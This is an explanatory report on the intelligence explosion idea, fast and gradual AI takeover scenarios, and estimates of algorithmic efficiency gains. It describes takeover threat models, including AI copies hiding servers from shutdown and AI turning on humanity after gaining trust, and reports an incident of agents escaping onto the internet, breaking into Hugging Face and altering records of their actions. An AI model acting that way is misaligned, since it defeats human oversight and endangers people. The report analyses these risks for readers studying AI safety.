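# The intelligence explosion in fast AI takeover scenarios: software progress and the time needed to redesign chips

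## What an intelligence explosion is and where the idea came from

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as years of advances compressed into months or less. The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Many scenarios in which AI systems quickly gain power over humans assume that such an explosion happens.

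Suppose a company's thousand researchers need a year to turn one AI model into a clearly better one, and the new model can do all of their work, including thinking up ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. The company puts many copies of it to work, and they finish the next model in six months. That model is an even better researcher, so its successor takes only three months. The company has hired nobody and bought no chips, so the speed-up comes entirely from each model being better at research than the one before.

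The doubtful step is the last one, that each round of improvement will be shorter than the one before. This doesn't follow from the easily accepted claim that a model as good as the staff could build a better model, and the idea's first advocates passed over it quickly.

### Good's argument and the gap in it

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) gave a fuller version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and far more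 economical machine. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, by which he meant only that science would advance far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

The most often quoted version of the idea comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and Good concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

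Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises support the claim that a better machine can follow, and perhaps another after that, but they don't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructed the argument and found that it depends on a "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker but can build a successor only 5% more intelligent than itself, that successor can manage only 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the one before, as Good required, but even an endless series of them would never be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original maker.

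The argument can also fail because of how long each round of improvement takes. If every machine is 10% better than its maker and every round takes a year, capability doubles roughly every seven years, and the doubling never gets faster. If each round takes longer than the last, progress slows down even though each machine is still 10% better than its maker.

Chalmers did not think that any of this defeats the argument. He pointed out that the thesis only needs to hold for enough steps to get from slightly above the human level to far above it. That is a fair reply, but the argument then depends on how quickly returns diminish over that range, which is an empirical question. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to Good's sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or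 if the research runs short of something that smarter machines do not supply, such as computing power or data.

### From Good to "recursive self-improvement"

Good wrote about machines that design better, and Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, added the idea of machines that design faster. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he reasoned that a community of artificial researchers as large as the human one would halve the time it takes for the cost of computing to fall by half. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. A machine might think the same thoughts a thousand times faster, or think better thoughts at the same speed. Present-day arguments usually combine the two, because a more efficient AI system can be used as more researchers, faster researchers or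 smarter ones.

Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, with popularising the now standard name for the process, "recursive self-improvement", and think it plausible that he coined it. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons why AI might pass far beyond the human level, and do so very quickly by human standards.

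Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, also made a bolder claim than Good's. He held that a process that is good at developing other processes, once applied to itself, should either level off or "FOOM", his word for a sudden runaway. He thought progress at anything like the human pace was extremely unlikely. The simplest growth equations give this some support, because steady growth in them requires an exact balance between better researchers and harder problems. But that balance can change over time. Cunningham and colleagues note that a feedback loop can be strong enough to accelerate progress for a while and then weaken, producing a temporary spurt that fits neither of Yudkowsky's two outcomes.

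Writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some reserve it for AI that has fully automated its own improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2026) applies it to any case in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. This report uses Ord's broader definition because it is more practical. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, but it may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion.

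### Three loops

AI could improve AI through better software, better chips or more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats these as separate feedback loops. The distinction matters for how sudden an explosion could be.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other techniques used to build and run models. Researchers and engineers at AI companies such as OpenAI do this work now. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips so that each one does more calculations per second. This work is now done by research and development staff at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips, taking over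 from the miners, hauliers, builders and factory staff who now supply, build and run the plants.

A software intelligence explosion is one that runs on the software loop alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version because AI systems are quickly getting better at AI research, and a company can put an improved model back to work almost at once, while new hardware takes longer because it has to be manufactured. Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last. It adds that if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, it could still cause one in combination with the other two loops, though later and more gradually.

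### Training, inference and effective compute

Computers train a model by running through huge amounts of text and practice tasks, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until its output improves. For the largest models, this can take three months or more. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer a customer's question or to do a research task.

The new researchers in the opening example are copies of a trained model. Training a human expert takes decades and produces one researcher, but once a model is trained, it can run in as many copies as the available chips allow. Chan and colleagues calculate that if models reached the level of expert AI researchers at about today's running costs, the chips of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The estimate depends on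 models reaching that level at those costs, and a million extra researchers would be worth much less if they all had to wait for the same experiments.

Compute means computation, or the chips that perform it. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a yardstick. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700. Cunningham and colleagues present this as a simple, incomplete measure. It does not show how much better models became at useful work, and an algorithmic improvement may help more at one scale than at another.

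Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its chips and halves the computation its software needs has four times the effective compute. In a software intelligence explosion, all the growth in effective compute comes from algorithmic efficiency while physical computation stays constant.

Researchers usually measure such gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The 700-fold gain is a little under three orders of magnitude. Forethought suggests that software could improve by about 12 more before it reaches physical limits. Training the first AI at the level of top humans might take 10<sup>29</sup> calculations, compared with roughly 10<sup>24</sup> for a human's learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would yield five of the 12. The other seven are Forethought's estimate of how far software could improve beyond the brain.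 There is little evidence to base this estimate on, and Forethought attaches very wide uncertainty to it. If software could improve by only a few orders of magnitude in total, a software explosion could begin as predicted but end quite soon.

### Exponential growth and faster

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. As an equation, with *A* for the level of AI capability or efficiency and *k* a constant:

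d*A*/d*t* = *kA*

The larger *A* is, the faster it rises, but the time it takes to double stays the same. Growth like this can be very fast, as when an AI industry's efficiency doubles every year, but it isn't an acceleration in the sense used here, which requires each doubling to take less time than the last.

Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the right-hand side of the equation is *A*² instead of *A*, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes three months and the third six weeks, and *A* exceeds every finite value within a year. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Economists normally model AI progress with equations whose right-hand side is some power of *A*, and in these equations all faster-than-exponential growth reaches a singularity.

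Ord shows that reaching infinity at a finite date is a side effect of the chosen equation. If the right-hand side is *A* log *A*, *A* grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. The number of zeros doubles in each period, so *A* goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100,000,000. This would still be an explosion in the ordinary sense of the word, so a proof that AI progress cannot reach infinity does not rule one out.

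### What the term means in current research

Papers published within weeks of each other in 2026 use "intelligence explosion" differently. Chan and colleagues mean that years of progress are compressed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues mean the point at which AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time". Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for AI progress that keeps speeding up without any increase in the number of human researchers or chips.

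If AI-run research delivered five years of progress in six months and then stalled, Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not, because their mathematical definition requires progress to be heading to infinity by a fixed date. The mathematical definition is much stricter, since anything that meets it must at some point pack years of progress into months and so meet the other definition too. Ord remarks that perhaps no one in the field expects progress to literally become infinite. People who work with such equations assume that some limit will take hold before the critical date and the equations will stop fitting.

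Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) use a looser definition in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, and told them that in an intelligence explosion, AI develops more advanced AI, "faster and better than the last time", so that growth is exponential and, past a certain point, humans are no longer needed. Taken literally, this definition is slightly inconsistent, because growth is faster than exponential if every round brings a greater proportional gain in less time. Most of the researchers were willing to discuss an explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, but they disagreed about when it would come and how fast it would go, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The sample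 was small and far from random. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, and the invitations went largely to people already working on self-improving AI or related methods.

From here on, "intelligence explosion" means AI doing AI research so fast that years of AI progress happen in months or less, which is how Chan and colleagues use the term. This meaning is the closest to what takeover scenarios describe, and it doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. It doesn't specify how long the rapid progress lasts or how capable the systems are when it ends.

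## What fast takeover scenarios need from the assumption

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over humans that humans cannot win back. An intelligence explosion would not have to end that way, since a system far more capable than any person might still do what people ask of it. To get from one to the other, the usual argument needs six premises:

1. AI automates AI research. This could happen at any speed.
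2. Progress accelerates, so that years of it happen in months. This is the intelligence explosion itself.
3. One AI system, or one developer, gets so far ahead that nobody can stop it. This depends heavily on speed.
4. The leading system's aims differ from ours. This doesn't depend on speed, though a developer in a hurry may test less.
5. Human oversight cannot find and correct the problem in time. This depends heavily on speed.
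6. The system takes power. This depends partly on speed, because a slow seizure gives people time to resist.

The first premise has better evidence than the second. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP, a think tank, examined their case and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but found that much less is known about how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous that would be. The argument is therefore weakest at the second premise, which two other premises depend on.

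The fourth premise also has a version in which people, rather than the AI, seek power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. Solving the problem of AI's aims would not remove this risk, because a small group that wants power could use an obedient system to get it, though the group would still need the decisive lead.

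### Decisive strategic advantage

The idea of a decisive lead comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked when a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination.

Bostrom's answer depends on the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. This length matters relative to the leading project's lead over the next one. If the leader is six months ahead and its takeoff lasts three days, it finishes before any other project's takeoff has begun. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, the second project is never far behind and has plenty of time to copy the leader. Bostrom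 thought that a moderate takeoff could have either result.

Whoever has such an advantage might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom discussed this case and thought a superintelligent system would be less likely to hold back, because it might lack a government's aversion to big gambles and would not have to keep many people in agreement.

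A takeoff of days leaves no time to manufacture new computers, so the AI in Bostrom's fast scenario has to run on existing ones. He suggested that if the software for human-level AI comes late, there might by then be far more computing power in the world than the first such system needs, and the system could spread onto it quickly.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) examines the previous step, from automated research to acceleration, which Good had taken for granted. Yudkowsky argued partly from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew several times larger without any sign that each gain took vastly more natural selection than the one before, so he inferred that the returns to better minds do not diminish steeply. This is weak evidence about AI research, which may run short of things that evolution never needed, such as chips for experiments. Yudkowsky gave no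 timetable. He expected most of the improvement to come from changes in software, and thought that an AI could buy or steal time on existing computers if it needed more.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithmic efficiency was rising by half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) in a decade. A leading company's chips might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and he argued that they would make that decade of progress in a year or less. In his calculation, a million times more research effort only has to make progress ten times faster.

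All of this gain comes from algorithms rather than chips made during the explosion, though Aschenbrenner assumed that companies would already own tens of millions of AI chips when it began. He thought an overnight explosion was implausible and sketched a slower path, in which AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026–27, at least 3 in 2027–28 and at least 10 in 2028–29. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage on either path, perhaps at first through hacking that disables an opponent's forces.

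### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The most detailed of these scenarios, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it automates its own research. It has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and replaces a system it has found to be untrustworthy. In the other, OpenBrain keeps racing, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone.

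Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write the scenario, explained its pace in a separate forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (2025). They assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027, then estimated how long human researchers would need for each further step without AI help and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Median date | Time to the next milestone with humans only | Speed-up from AI |
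|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder in AI research, but is faster and cheap to copy | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for the whole research job | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
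| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

The human-only estimates add up to well over a century of research, done in about 13 months. But the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

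The forecast holds training compute fixed. Like Chan and colleagues, Kokotajlo and Lifland focused on software because new chips take much longer to arrive. *AI 2027* therefore describes a software intelligence explosion, at least until superintelligence arrives.

In *AI 2027*, the other companies trail OpenBrain by three to nine months. That gap would hardly matter in a takeoff lasting decades, but in the racing ending OpenBrain goes from a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 to superintelligence in December. A competitor six months behind would by then have very good automated coders but no automated researchers.

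Taking power is slower. In the same ending, the AI spends more than two years gaining governments' trust and building a robot economy with their help, and it makes a deal with a weaker Chinese system. It turns on humanity only in 2030. The explosion gives it the lead, but it needs factories before it can do without people.

AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since changed its dates several times. Even at publication, 2027 was only its single most likely year for AI that matches humans generally, and its median dates were later. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July.

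The forecasts then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was a new outside estimate of how much AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic, which they reckon is five months ahead of the scenario.

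The length of the takeoff matters more to the takeover argument than its starting date, and estimates of that length have also changed less. The original forecast put it at about a year. In February 2026, Kokotajlo gave a median of about one year and Lifland a median of about two. Lifland had put the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years. In some runs of the AI Futures Project model, the intelligence explosion stalls and reaching superintelligence requires more computing power, so the time needed to make and install chips affects when superintelligence arrives.

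### What acceleration does to oversight and to small leads

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues argue that the speed of an intelligence explosion would damage both oversight and the balance of power. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they regard such an explosion as far from certain, but they want governments to prepare for one.

Chan and colleagues are concerned that humans might have little or no oversight of automated AI research, according to GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. People who do research themselves notice faults as they work and keep up the skills to fix them. Chan and colleagues expect both the noticing and the skills to fade as humans take less part, according to a Chinese news account, *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper* (Dong, 2026). Faster development makes this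 worse. If a safety team needs three months to examine a model and the company finishes a new one every month, the company will have finished three newer models by the time the team reports.

Oversight can also fail at the present pace of AI progress, without an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, working on a cybersecurity test, coordinated with one another and got onto the internet without permission. Dong recounts that they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident supports the claim that oversight is fragile, but it is little help in estimating how much more fragile acceleration would make it.

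Chan and colleagues observe that existing checks on power, both between and within states, rest on the assumption that no party can vastly out-think and outperform the others. An intelligence explosion could break that assumption by turning a modest lead into a decisive one.

Suppose two companies progress at the same rate, with one six months ahead. The leader's advantage is half a year of progress at the ordinary pace. If automated research then makes the leader ten times faster, it gains five years of progress at that ordinary pace in the six months before its rival reaches the same starting point. The lead is still six months on the calendar, but the gap in ability is ten times as wide. The gap will narrow again if the leader hits diminishing returns while the rival is still improving quickly, and it may never widen if the rival steals the leader's software.

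A government that expects such a gap has a reason to act before it opens. GovAI warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. The belief that an explosion is near would be enough to create this danger, even if the belief turned out to be false.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that any single project could pull so far ahead. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for at the time. Hanson accepted that growth might speed up dramatically, as it has before. In his estimates, which Aschenbrenner reproduces, the world economy doubled every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under modern industry. Hanson thought the next jump might cut the doubling time to weeks or months.

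He denied that one small team would control the jump. In his view, useful progress consists mostly of many modest improvements that different people find, sell, copy and build on. Farming and industry made some regions much richer than others, but no single village or factory took control of the world. For an AI project to take over, its private improvements would have to outpace those of everyone else combined.

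Yudkowsky replied that economic history is a poor guide because the human brain stayed the same throughout it, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves its own ability to make further improvements. He argued that fairly small changes to the brain gave humans control over chimpanzees, with no trade in brain improvements between the two species. He also doubted that AI projects could share much, since an improvement to one system's design might be useless in a system built differently.

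The most dramatic version of Yudkowsky's view, in which a small project with one great insight overtakes the world, looks less plausible given how AI has developed since then. Thousands of researchers at several companies now work on the leading models, using enormous amounts of hardware that is easy to see. Secrets also leak. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the finished model.

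Hanson's view hasn't entirely held up either. He expected capable AI to need a large stock of separately built knowledge and tools, but a single general method of training has produced models that can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. Improvements also spread less freely than he supposed. According to Aschenbrenner, university researchers contribute little to the leading models, partly because companies keep a large body of know-how secret.

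So Hanson's argument is stronger than Yudkowsky's when the project is a lone one in a basement. His objection is weaker against a large company that already has much of the world's AI talent and stops publishing. Whether such a company could pull far ahead of its rivals depends on how much faster its research becomes and how soon they copy or steal the results. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could have measured either factor in 2008.

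### Takeover without an explosion

Several writers have described how humans could lose power without an intelligence explosion or a single winner. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought that one system suddenly seizing power was probably not how things would go wrong.

In his first story, companies and governments use AI to pursue measurable goals, such as profits, reported crime or how satisfied people say they are. The systems become very good at improving these numbers, including by misleading people, and the numbers gradually stop reflecting what people cared about. Society grows richer and harder to understand, and human judgement gradually loses influence over its direction.

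The second story still involves AI systems that seek power. Training happens to produce some systems that behave well because good behaviour gains them influence. They spread through the economy, and people come to depend on them. Then a shock such as a war or a natural disaster causes some of them to fail or defect, which leads others to do the same, and humans cannot regain control.

Even Christiano's slow takeoff was fairly fast. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he defined it as a takeoff in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He has since become much more worried about speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

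In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dropped a different part of the argument, the claim that AI systems would have to be smarter than humans to overpower them. He argued that numbers might be enough. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and he estimated that the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies shared an aim that conflicted with ours, they could earn money, recruit human allies and set up sites with their own servers, out of reach of anyone who wanted to switch them off.

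This argument includes no self-improvement, but the change is still sudden because a very large workforce comes into being as soon as one model is good enough. The argument also requires the copies to work together against humans without being caught early, and Karnofsky's numbers are not evidence that they would.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues went furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could end up with very little say over their future even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A state funded by taxes on automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is true of some governments with large oil revenues. Companies and countries that keep humans in charge also lose ground to those that don't.

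Without the explosion, these scenarios have no single winner and much less surprise. In Christiano's first story and in that of Kulveit and colleagues, the change happens in plain view. In Christiano's second story and in Karnofsky's, AI spreads openly and only the final break is sudden. In all four, humans may still lose power for good. Oversight still fails, but because people depend on the systems or cannot risk falling behind competitors who use them, rather than because events move too fast for the overseers.

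Slower takeover scenarios are easier to believe because they don't need AI progress to become ten times faster, but harder to believe because they need people to watch a problem grow for years and still not fix it. Governments phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer fairly quickly, but they have been much slower to cut carbon emissions, where acting alone costs more. AI looks more like carbon emissions, since a company or country that holds back gives up money and military strength.

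According to Dong, Chan and colleagues estimate that legal, institutional and physical safeguards take years to put in place. Only safeguards that already exist will help in an explosion that lasts one year. If AI takes twenty years to push humans aside, people can still build safeguards during that time, provided they do it while they have the influence to make them last.

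## How fast AI algorithms have been improving

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion usually start from how fast algorithms are already improving. Aschenbrenner estimates that they become more efficient by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Other estimates range from less than 2 times a year to 20 times or more. Over three years, a threefold yearly gain would make software 27 times more efficient, while a tenfold yearly gain would make it 1,000 times more efficient.

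### Measuring what computation does not explain

Researchers measure gains in algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much computation models from different years needed to reach the same level of performance, such as a test score. Suppose a model trained in 2021 with 10<sup>24</sup> calculations answered 60% of a set of exam questions correctly, and a model trained in 2023 got the same score with 10<sup>23</sup>. Efficiency would have risen tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

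Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so researchers usually use the way scores rose with computation among older models to estimate how much computation the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. For example, suppose the 2023 model scored 70% using 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, and the methods of 2021 would have needed 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The newer methods are then 40 times as efficient, which over two years is an improvement of about 6.3 times a year.

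In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI used about as much computation to train gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Judging by how scores rose with computation among OpenAI's other models, Ho puts the improvement at 2 to 5 times a year. Over five years, that could mean a gain of 32-fold to 3,000-fold.

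Researchers attribute to better algorithms any AI progress that added computation doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that extra inputs don't account for. Both estimates therefore include the effects of anything the researchers forgot to count. In AI, that includes better training data, which few people would call an algorithm.

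### The main estimates

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and to reason. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to their errors. In simplified form:

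*L* = *A* / (*N* e<sup>*nt*</sup>)<sup>α</sup> + *B* / (*D* e<sup>*dt*</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of text it was trained on, and *t* is the date in years. *A*, *B*, α and β describe how the error shrinks as models and datasets grow. *n* and *d* represent algorithmic progress, which each year makes a model perform as if it were somewhat larger and had been trained on somewhat more text. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so *n* + *d* is the growth rate of effective compute from better algorithms.

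Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement per year that is usually rounded to 3. Extended over 2014 to 2023, rates like this imply a gain of about 22,000-fold, but they cautioned that they had not seen a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than algorithms did.

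Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also used a statistical model. Cunningham and colleagues report the model's estimate as 3.5 times a year for the whole training process, but this figure mostly reflects pretraining because companies publish very little about how much computation they use for post-training. Ho's own best guess in 2026, with post-training fully included, was 10 times a year. The 700-fold gain in training a model to GPT-2's level between 2019 and 2026 equals about 2.5 times a year.

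These figures all measure training. The compute needed to run a finished model matters too, because it determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore relies mainly on *The price of progress* (2025), which tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For models that anyone can download, the cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

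The price of using AI has fallen much faster than algorithms have improved, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score required. Tadepalli explains that the drop also reflects cheaper hardware, changes in what companies charge, and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

| Estimate | What it covers | Data and method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
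| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | Statistical model of 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 (95% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Whole training process, but mostly pretraining | Statistical model, published in 2025 | 3.5 times | 2–40 (95% interval) |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | Whole training process | Personal judgement based on earlier studies, February 2026 | 10 times | 2–50 (80% interval) |
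| Cunningham and colleagues | Training to GPT-2's level of text prediction | Comparison of 2019 with 2026 | 2.5 times | None given |
| *The price of progress* | Running a model at a fixed score on science questions | Prices of downloadable models, April 2024 to November 2025, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 (90% interval) |

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the central figures in the table are close to 3, but Ho's guess is 10. Post-training explains part of the difference. In Epoch AI's list of estimates, the first models that reasoned at length before answering gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times more training computation. Estimates that cover only pretraining miss this gain. But estimates based on test scores may be too high, because companies can tune their models to well-known tests without making them equally good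 at other work. Ho thinks this effect is real but modest.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can depend as much on the method of calculation as on the measure of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and others combined many tests into one index of capability and estimated that algorithms improved 6-fold, 10-fold or 20-fold a year, depending on the method.

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to plot the training computation of models that reach a given score and see how fast it falls. Often only a few models reach that score, which can lead to absurd results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, algorithms would become about 244 million (5<sup>12</sup>) times more efficient in a year. More plausible estimates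 can also rest on almost as few models.

Statistical models use more data but need stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that everyone has equally good software at any given time. But some companies have better algorithms and data than others, and if those companies also use the most computation, the formula may attribute progress to the wrong cause. Whitfill showed, in what Ho called "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", that this could distort the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower than estimated.

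Some computation also goes uncounted. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% of the computation to train. If researchers count only the small model's training, this looks like a gain of more than thirty times, but developers had to train the large model first. Distillation can reduce the computation needed for existing abilities, but it does not by itself produce a model better than the larger one.

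Ho concludes that progress is probably "several times per year" and that nobody should be confident in a more exact number. This is a serious gap in the evidence because, in Tadepalli's calculations, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion would happen, more than any other input.

### Where the gains came from

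High estimates are also hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year, it should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but Ho points out that the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Even a 22,000-fold gain is hard to trace to specific inventions.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used experiments to try to explain the gains. They first ran ablations on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. In each ablation, they replaced one component of the modern system with an older one and measured how much more computation the system then needed to do equally well. The components included the method for adjusting the model's numbers during training and the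 way the model represents word order. Most of the replacements increased the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching to transformers from an older type of network, predicted an improvement of 21.7 times. When Gundlach and colleagues made all the changes at once, they got 7.9 times. They then included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested, one of which was better data, and reached about 76 times, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

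All of these tests used small models, so the researchers checked whether the gains depended on size. They trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with components like those used in 2017, and an LSTM, a common design for language models before transformers. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words, while a transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly.

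For each type, they measured how the error fell as training computation rose. Some error always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest followed a simple rule, where *C* is computation and *k* and *a* are constants:

avoidable error = *k* × *C*<sup>–*a*</sup>

A higher *a* means that the network improves more with each increase in computation. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the retro one, so the components introduced since 2017 save about the same proportion of computation at any scale. It was only 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Given these exponents, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation makes that advantage about 1.9 times larger.

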